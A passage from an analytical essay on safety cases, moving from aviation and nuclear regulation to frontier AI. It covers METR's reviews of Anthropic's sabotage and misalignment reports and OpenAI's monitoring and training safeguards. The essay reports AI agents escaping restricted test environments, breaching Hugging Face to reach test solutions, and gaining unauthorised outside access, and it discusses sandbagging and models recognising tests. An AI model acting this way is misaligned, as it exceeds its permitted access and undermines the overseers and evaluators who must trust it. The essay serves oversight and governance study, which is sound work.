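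Airliner manufacturers submit a "system safety assessment", which resembles a safety case but is organised around compliance with a rule. Air traffic services use safety cases under that name. The *Safety Case Development Manual* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes two types: a unit safety case, used to argue that an existing service is safe, and a project safety case, used for a change to that service. Under the manual, authors state their assumptions, limitations and outstanding safety issues alongside the argument.

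This is closer to McDermid and Kelly's limited claim than to airliner certification, because controllers have to keep handling traffic while engineers replace their radar displays. Somebody still needs to resolve any outstanding issue, or the service has to be limited until they do, for example to fewer aircraft per hour.

Drone regulators have moved away from asking each operator to write a complete safety argument from scratch. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority used to require an "operating safety case" for riskier flights, but in 2025 it began replacing this with a version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that EASA also accepts. The operator first classifies the risk to people on the ground, based mainly on the drone's size and speed and how many people are below. It then classifies the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two classifications determine how strong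 the safeguards must be and how much evidence the operator needs.

SORA starts by assuming that the drone is out of control, whatever the cause. The classes would depend on the town below and the helicopters nearby, so the survey firm could not leave the lost radio link (H9) blank because it had not yet worked out what the drone would do. The firm would also have to show that the drone stays within its planned area. The method therefore gives an unanalysed fault a severe class by default, much as a precautionary rule would. Its weakness is that a general scheme can miss local facts, such as the helipad, which the firm learned about only from a site visit.

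### Machine learning

Neural networks are difficult for an approval process that first classifies failures and then requires evidence to match each classification. Engineers can still judge what would happen if the drone's vision software (H10) missed a wire, but the usual evidence, a failure rate or compliance with DO-178C, is poorly suited to neural networks.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance" to fill part of this gap. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and checks that the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation.

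EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model fully, and expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as monitoring its output or switching to a backup. For the drone, that would mean assuming the model will miss a wire and making sure the separate proximity sensor stops the aircraft in time. The FAA makes a similar demand for jammed controls. This approach works for a drone that can safely stop in mid-air, but it would be much harder to apply to a function with no simple backup, such as recognising a runway when every other landing aid has failed.

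## Whether assessors notice what has been left unresolved

A caveat, an open entry in a hazard log or a stated assumption about pilots protects people only if a reviewer sees it and acts on it. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them, so recording the open hazards in them made no difference to its decision.

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often she would have approved a bad safety case. Let s be the chance that she approves a sound case and u the chance that she approves an unsound one. After she approves,

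odds that the case is sound = previous odds × s / u.

If an assessor approves 90% of sound safety cases and 30% of unsound ones, her signature triples the odds that a case is sound. A reviewer who signs without reading approves both kinds equally often, so her signature leaves the odds unchanged. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander, two safety researchers, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people although it could not have revealed bad news. They drew the idea from past accidents.

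### Faults that recur

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod's safety case was unusual. He listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and several of them make an unresolved hazard harder to find. The documents were obscurely worded and too long, sometimes to justify the consultants' invoices. Some of the consultants had never seen the aircraft. They also set out to argue that it was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe.

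Auditors often missed these faults because they checked the process and not the content. Haddon-Cave recounts that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of this kind could have been satisfied after confirming that the Nimrod had a hazard log and that hazard H73 was in it.

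Tim Kelly described seven "traps" in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which Haddon-Cave thought many people who sell safety cases should be made to read. In the most relevant trap, the "approximation to the truth", someone writing a safety case draws a diagram claiming that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence, although the claim oversimplifies what the log records.

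The survey drone's safety case could easily contain this fault. A reviewer who looked only at the diagram would see a claim with evidence beneath it, but no hollow diamond marking the claim as undeveloped. If she opened the log, she would find the battery fire, the lost radio link and the vision software error all unresolved. The reference to the log is accurate, so an audit of the paper trail would still pass the case.

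*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell and colleagues, is based partly on a survey of real safety arguments and includes similar faults. One fault is ignoring available counter-evidence, and another is arguing from ignorance, such as treating a system as safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Kelly's trap is an unusual version of the first, since the author cites the counter-evidence as support.

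Kelly also warns that large, colourful diagrams can make people overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

These lists help a reviewer know what to look for, but they can't give a value for u because they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, often after an accident. Nobody can count the faults that every reviewer missed.

### What nuclear inspectors look for

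Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has turned much of this experience into advice for its own staff. Its guide *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings and Kelly's list of traps in an appendix, and encourages inspectors to read the original chapters on the Nimrod.

The regulator expects the author of a safety case to explain its potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary or main conclusions, and to give a timescale for resolving each outstanding issue. An inspector should not have to discover them in a log. Another appendix describes problems that the regulator has found in real nuclear safety cases, including several ways in which an unresolved matter can disappear from view:

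- The author moves a problem that should have been solved already into a "forward action plan" with uncertain dates.
- An early chapter includes an unsupported assumption, such as that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later chapters treat it as a fact.
- Different people approve many separate documents, and everybody assumes that the whole safety case must therefore be adequate.
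- The author adds a safety margin to allow for one uncertainty, then uses up the same margin to excuse a different weakness.

The regulator also notices that when authors rely on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim and rarely ask for more work. It points out that sound judgement must sometimes oppose the claim or call for more work. An inspector can check this quite easily by counting how often the experts in a safety case reached a conclusion inconvenient for its author. If they never did, she has reason to look harder at all their judgements.

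This is better advice than a general instruction to be sceptical, because each item gives the inspector something to look for. Nuclear inspectors also have more power than most reviewers, since a project can have "hold points" that it may not pass until the regulator has assessed the safety case. But good instructions don't show that inspectors succeed, and the appendix records only the faults they caught.

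### Appointing someone to disagree

Another of Kelly's traps is an "imbalance of skills". A safety case needs somebody to build it and somebody to challenge its assumptions, and too often nobody challenges them. An organisation can deal with this by appointing somebody to argue that the system is unsafe. That person may notice an open hazard that a neutral reader would pass over, because the hazard supports their argument.

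Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team has a similar purpose. It reviewed the company's 2025 and early 2026 reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The Anthropic risk report of August 2026 also includes Claude's own review of the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model has harmful goals its developers did not intend. Claude may catch errors that people miss, but if it were misaligned, it would be a poor judge of that chapter.

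A challenger who works for the author's manager may prefer to find small faults, since a large one could delay everyone's project. This is one argument for bringing in outsiders.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date of review | Anthropic's claim | What METR had access to | Main point in dispute |
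|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review, test data and interviews with staff | Whether a model could act on bad goals without revealing them in its written reasoning |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Whether the tests work on a model that recognises them, and how capable it is |
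| May 2026 | The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The report and a private supplement about the evidence | Whether a small staff survey could support the claim |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment is low | Only the internal version of the report | The report's method |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Whether models had already crossed an early warning threshold |

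METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review. The source for the October 2026 review is a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR's five agreements with Anthropic could mean that Anthropic was right each time, or that METR is reluctant to disagree. The details of the reviews give some reason to think METR was paying attention. An earlier draft of the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it, which nobody could tell from the report alone.

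METR also uncovered unfinished work by asking questions during the second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check and thought those environments looked no more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's concern.

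Anthropic admitted to METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than the report claimed. That was good news about the model, but METR became slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. This is sensible, because an error that the author missed makes it more likely that there are others.

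### A survey of sixteen employees

The May 2026 review contains the clearest example of an approximation to the truth. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had already passed most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

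METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the basis for that sentence. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five employees did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no".

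Even the other fifteen answers were weak evidence. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was nearly zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. It also objected that the survey's title and wording could have encouraged reassuring answers, and that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

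METR wrote two versions of this review. The updated one omits the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but METR (2026) published both versions and recommended reading the original. Otherwise the correction would have removed the public record of the mistake.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the conclusion may have been true, but Anthropic's safety argument did not support it. Someone who saw only that METR "agreed" could easily miss this.

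A developer also can't use this kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model, since public use comes after release. And a clean record may only mean that nobody has found the incidents yet. METR wrote in March 2026 that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. The incident happened in a cybersecurity test, not in public use, so METR's statement was accurate, but METR did not know about the incident when it assessed the model.

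Anthropic had missed the incident too. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, but not the set that included the incident. It came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR's outside review, before the reviewers had read anything. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another late discovery. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The gap must have begun before the company wrote its February report. A reviewer who only compared that report with a list of known problems could not have found the gap, because nobody had listed it.

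### What reviewers may publish

Under the agreement for the May 2026 review, Anthropic could redact sensitive passages or veto publication, but it did neither. It had the same powers over the October review, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the power to veto can matter even if Anthropic never uses it, since a reviewer may soften her criticism to avoid a veto.

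METR had much more information for the November review. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

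More access also led to more secrecy. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, so the public at least knows that something is missing. But outsiders still have to take METR's word for part of the argument, much as the RAF had to take QinetiQ's. Outsiders have better reason to trust METR than the RAF had to trust QinetiQ, because METR has shown that it reads the reports.

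### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

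NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

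Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR's team is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs permission to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else next year. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its research depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them.

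An evaluator inside the company has a better chance of finding a hazard that nobody has written down. She can hear engineers complain about a failed scan, or ask why a test was cancelled. But she may also come to share her new colleagues' assumptions, as the FAA shared Boeing's about how pilots would respond. Her colleagues at METR may find it hard to correct this because, according to Clubic, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

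There is little to judge the team by so far. METR's *Updates* page lists no report from the team as of its latest entry, dated 5 November 2026. The November review is not an early result, because Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, has said that METR's work on the company's research speed began well before the embedding and was separate from it.

### An experiment with planted hazards

Researchers could estimate how often reviewers miss an open hazard by planting one. They would take the safety case for a retired or invented system, choose one hazard that could destroy it, and prepare four versions that differ only in how the author treats that hazard:

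| Version | Treatment of the hazard |
|---|---|
| Resolved | Closed, with good evidence |
| Declared | Open, and the summary says so |
| Buried | Open in the log, but the main diagram claims that every hazard is mitigated |
| Closed on paper | Marked "Tolerable", with no evidence |

Each reviewer would get one version at random and a realistic amount of time to review it, and would have to approve the system, approve it with limits, or reject it. The researchers would record whether the reviewer mentioned the hazard and, separately, whether it affected the decision. They would use the version with the hazard resolved to identify reviewers who object to everything.

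If reviewers spotted the declared hazard but still approved the system without limits, disclosure would be a much weaker protection than supporters of limited claims suppose. If they caught the buried hazard less often than the declared one, regulators would have a strong reason to require authors to put open hazards in the summary. And if they approved the version that closed the hazard on paper more often than the other two unsafe versions, that would support the worry that banning open hazards encourages people to close them without doing the work.

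The researchers would need only about 160 reviewers, 40 per version, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 80% at the usual 5% significance level. They could also tell half of the reviewers to argue against the safety case, to test whether appointing a challenger helps, but they would need more reviewers to measure that effect within each version.

Reviewers in a study would probably do better than they do at work, because people who know they are being studied tend to read carefully, and no project manager would be waiting for their signature. Airports address a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check during ordinary shifts. A regulator could similarly plant hazards in safety cases under real review, provided it revealed them before anyone acted on the result.

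A cheaper method is to give the same real safety case to two reviewers who do not talk to each other. If one finds n₁ unresolved hazards, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose two reviewers find 12 and 10 hazards, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they have probably missed about one. This formula assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the number they missed is probably higher.

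## Whether a safety claim can be made for frontier AI when its hazards cannot all be listed

A reviewer can compare a safety case with the system's hazard log, but nobody can write a complete log for a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The drone firm knows what its drone is for, whereas a frontier developer releases one model to millions of people, who may ask it to do almost anything.

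The developer also finds out what the model can do only after training it. Traditional engineers design a system to a specification and can ask how each part might fail to meet it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that AI developers instead train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to discover what it has learned. Its abilities can change when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not know that the model has changed.

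Because they can't list every hazard, developers have mostly argued about what their models are able to do.

### The inability argument

An inability argument is the claim that a model could not do serious harm even if it had no safeguards and somebody tried to make it do so. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. Barrett and colleagues took their seven-part fragment from this template. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument. The alternatives are a control argument, in which safeguards stop a capable model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, in which a capable model will consistently behave well.

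The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into two claims, that the model would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". A developer supports the claim about conventional attacks in four steps.

1. It describes the ways the model might help an attacker. Each has an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically minded non-expert looking for security flaws in a power station. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
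2. It chooses tasks to stand in for the real attack. Security specialists already use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.
3. It sets a limit on the score. Experiments show how well the non-expert, and an apprentice one tier above, do on the same tasks without the model. The model has to leave the non-expert short of the apprentice's level.
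4. It runs the tests, using better prompts, extra tools and further training to get the best performance it can. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the testers didn't try very hard.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might fail. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer can't test for them. A company that wants to release its model may choose to test it on tasks the model is bad at. A hostile state may have private data that would let it train the model to perform better than the developer's testers could. The model might even underperform on purpose, although in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of the time. They leave whoever writes a full safety case to answer most of these defeaters.

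An inability argument works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI can't use one for Astra in cybersecurity, because Astra broke out of a hardened browser in expert tests. Developers can still use one for weaker models and for dangers where the best models fail the tests. Otherwise, they have to argue from their safeguards or from the model's behaviour, and people know much less about how to do either.

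### Attacks that nobody has thought of

The second claim covers everything else. Conventional and novel attacks are opposites, so any possible attack must be one or the other. Goemans and colleagues therefore treat the division as logically complete, with no need for evidence. They are right, but the division is complete only because it counts every attack that nobody has imagined as novel, and the developer still has to show that the risk from novel attacks is acceptable.

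Testing before release can't rule out unknown attacks, because a tester can't design a test for them. Goemans and colleagues therefore rely on monitoring after release. The developer would watch how people use the model, share information with governments and security groups, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appeared, and take the model offline if the safety case failed. They name two defeaters: the harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. The plan also fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

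Even if the monitoring works perfectly, it shows only that the developer will notice a novel attack and respond within some period, which is seven days in Barrett and colleagues' fragment. The argument also needs the premise that no novel attack could do unacceptable harm in that time. Suppose a malicious program starts on one company's network and the number of companies it has reached doubles every day. It will have reached 128 companies after seven days but only 8 after three, so a faster response helps a great deal. If the attacker releases the program on 10,000 networks at once, the response time hardly matters. Taking the model offline also does not stop a program it has already helped to write.

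Barrett and colleagues found another difficulty when they tried to apply Assurance 2.0 to the monitoring. If the developer can't eliminate doubt about whether its monitoring is fast enough, Bloomfield and Rushby's rules allow it to carry that doubt forward only after assessing the risk. It must therefore estimate how likely a novel attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day and how much harm the attack would do. But the developer chose monitoring because it could not foresee these attacks, so it lacks the information it needs to make those estimates. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects other AI dangers.

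How serious this is depends on what the monitor detects. A monitor that detects known methods of attack is little help against a new one, but one that detects when a model has crossed a boundary can work even if nobody predicted the method. For example, in September 2026 one of OpenAI's models found a way onto the live internet from an environment that was supposed to have no connection. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

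OpenAI also has a rule for unexplained alerts that, in effect, treats them as serious until someone shows otherwise. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

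Boundaries of this kind are easy to define inside a laboratory, where any connection to the internet is a violation, but much harder to define for customers. For example, a model searching a bank's network for security flaws may be working for the bank or for a thief.

### Whether resilience solves the problem

Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers put more emphasis on resilience, which here means limiting the harm from an event whatever caused it. They argue that resilience will be sufficient.

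In aviation, the rule on jammed controls and the 787's steel battery enclosure both work because engineers can describe the worst outcome without knowing its cause. A control can jam only in a position it can reach, and a battery stores a known amount of energy.

The same approach can work against some cyberattacks. Suppose a hospital keeps backups that are not connected to its network, and has shown that it can restore its computers in two days and treat patients on paper in the meantime. An assessor then has to find out how much harm two days without computers would do. The hospital's doctors can estimate that fairly well without knowing which attack wiped the machines, so the assessor avoids Barrett and colleagues' circle for this kind of harm.

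But backups can't make stolen medical records private again, or protect patients if an attacker quietly changes their doses, so somebody still has to list the kinds of harm. That list is shorter than a list of attacks, and people have much more experience compiling it, but nobody can prove it is complete.

The AI developer also doesn't own the hospital. A developer that relied on resilience in its safety case for a model released worldwide would need evidence about hospitals, banks and power companies that it has never dealt with. It has more control over its own release. If it gives a new model to a thousand vetted users first, the harm from an unknown ability is limited to what those users and their accounts allow before somebody notices. This resembles Rushby's account of a new airliner, in which a small fleet's first six months provide the evidence for a larger fleet.

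Resilience can therefore support the claim that some kinds of harm will stay below a stated size in a stated setting, but not the claim that there is no risk of novel attacks.

### AI researchers and safety engineers

The people who proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024 mostly worked in AI governance and safety. Safety engineers have since objected to their approach.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, restrict the safety claim to catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill tens of thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, mainly because developers' own safety policies focus on these risks. Their sketch of a safety case treats the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketched safety case allows for a year of improvement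 in prompting and tools, and for some further training, after which it expires and the developer must write a new one.

A developer can finish working through a short list of named catastrophes. But it is not obvious how the sketch's evidence could support its figure. Under the testing formula for failure rates, showing a rate of one in ten million per year takes about 30 million years without a failure, and the sketch relies instead on tests of what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, decided against a numerical limit because they thought that connecting test results to one would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach".

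Feakins and colleagues have a more basic complaint, that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out most of the work that supports one. An airliner is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. They think too many AI safety cases amount to testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong.

They would have developers keep hazard logs and maintain a safety argument from before training until the model is retired. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, a developer can't remove every trace of weapons-related science from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training can also make the model flatter its users. The risk owner might accept some extra flattery in exchange for the refusals,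 and the record would show that someone had made this choice.

Feakins and colleagues also question the restriction to catastrophes. They ask whether giving a model a goal that differs from what its developers want becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anybody, so a safety claim limited to catastrophes could have been true throughout the break-in.

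One of their criticisms of the cyber template is that Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. The problem lay in that missing argument. Once Barrett and colleagues had drawn in part of it, with its three stages and seven days, it was much easier to see what the monitoring failed to establish.

AI researchers can object that a log begun before training would be nearly empty, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The objection rests on late discovery, which Lee and colleagues describe, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. But incompleteness is a poor reason not to keep a log, since the MOD's hazard logs also stay unfinished for years. Feakins and colleagues think developers already do part of this work by publishing test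 results and system cards (reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards). To serve as a log, a system card would also have to give each risk a status and an owner.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, including Haddon-Cave's adviser McDermid, object that frontier AI safety cases consider a model's abilities separately from the setting where people will use it. They propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) safety case that combines an argument about the model, an argument about the wider system around it (including the people who oversee it), and an ethical argument about matters such as privacy and fairness.

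Hazards are much easier to list when a safety case covers one specific use. If a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, doctors can name a specific danger, such as recommending a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. They can also say who should catch the mistake. This approach works better for the hospital than for the developer, which can't write a separate argument for every use its customers will find. The developer could sensibly state what it has shown about the model and leave each customer with a dangerous use to write the rest, but then nobody would be responsible for uses that no customer has declared.

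According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety cases could have this effect because their authors know from the start what the conclusion has to be.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the fault Greenblatt found is what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety", and that a properly run safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk. Barrett and colleagues accept that safety case authors will be biased and propose to balance them with challengers, first inside the team, then elsewhere in the company, then outside it. They compare this to a trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk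 of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different attitude.

The comparison with a trial is weaker than it looks, because a defendant doesn't choose the prosecutor or deliver the verdict. There is also little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem reasonable, not because anyone has shown conclusively that they work. Greenblatt's doubt therefore stands, but it applies to oil platforms as much as to AI. The alternative, publishing evidence without a claim, would leave readers to decide what the evidence shows.

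### What developers claimed in 2026

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is complex in new ways.

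The accompanying guidelines concern safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of them:

- Don't reward a model for cheating on its training tasks.
- Track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop.
- Attack the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) with partly trained versions of the same model, to find the gaps first.
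- Store records of what the model did where nobody can alter them.
- Pause a run automatically when a priority alert goes off.

These precautions are useful, but they are not yet an argument that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer followed certain procedures. A developer who followed every guideline would still have to explain why the resulting risk is acceptable. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

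By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases, a new process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, its tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment during research.

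The top-level claims that researchers have proposed, and that developers have made, differ a good deal in what they promise.

| Source | Top-level claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues, template | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Novel attacks, and defeaters listed without full answers |
| Buhl and colleagues, sketch | The chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year | Smaller harms |
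| Feakins and colleagues, example | The system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" | Any hazardous event besides the two in the example |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Whether the tests work on a model that recognises them |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The risk from misalignment is low | Whether the method was sound, which METR questioned |
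| OpenAI, November 2026 | The protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access | How far anyone can rely on alignment |

Anthropic's wording is the most cautious, since a risk can be "very low but not negligible" while some hazards are unresolved. But the phrase describes the size of the risk, not how sure Anthropic is about it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine all day and whose record shows that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. No comparable record exists for "very low" in an AI risk report, because developers have issued few such reports and the events in question would be rare even if the reports were wrong.

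OpenAI's decisions in August were in some ways more informative than a top-level claim. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while using smaller runs to collect "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security. An outsider could tell what was unresolved, what OpenAI was doing about it, and what it would not do in the meantime.

### Whether OpenAI had listed the Hugging Face hazard

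The July incident began in an internal test of hacking ability. As The Tribune describes OpenAI's account, the agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages. They then moved through OpenAI's research systems, found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and reached the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database.

OpenAI had evidently thought of this in the most general terms, since it ran the test in a restricted environment, which is meant to keep a model from doing something unwanted outside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the incident, covers risks from models that get round "oversight mechanisms", in some cases even when only OpenAI is using the models.

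OpenAI seems to have ranked the hazard too low in this setting. It later explained that it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. An evaluation fell into neither category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development only for models that had reached the Critical threshold, and the models in this test had not.

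Nobody had listed the specific flaw in the package server, because nobody knew it existed. The type of hazard had been identified, but not the route by which it would occur. Most hazards are like this when described in enough detail. Boeing, for example, had listed a false activation of MCAS but had not tested it with all the alerts that a faulty sensor sets off. The hazard logs that Feakins and colleagues want would have shown how OpenAI described the danger, which class it chose and when. Outsiders have to piece this together from several documents, which is a good argument for keeping such logs.

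The 2024 cyber template by Goemans and colleagues would not have helped, because it is designed for decisions about release and covers people who use a model to attack others. This attack happened before release, and no person ordered it. Goemans and colleagues mention AI systems acting autonomously as a subject for later research and describe such abilities as speculative.

OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its new monitoring and found that the system could have sent an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but limited, because a monitor built after an accident would be expected to catch the same accident. The September escape is better evidence because it was new. It also shows that adding a hazard to the list doesn't stop it from happening again. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced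 models for 11 days afterwards to strengthen its security.

### What the law asks about unresolved risks

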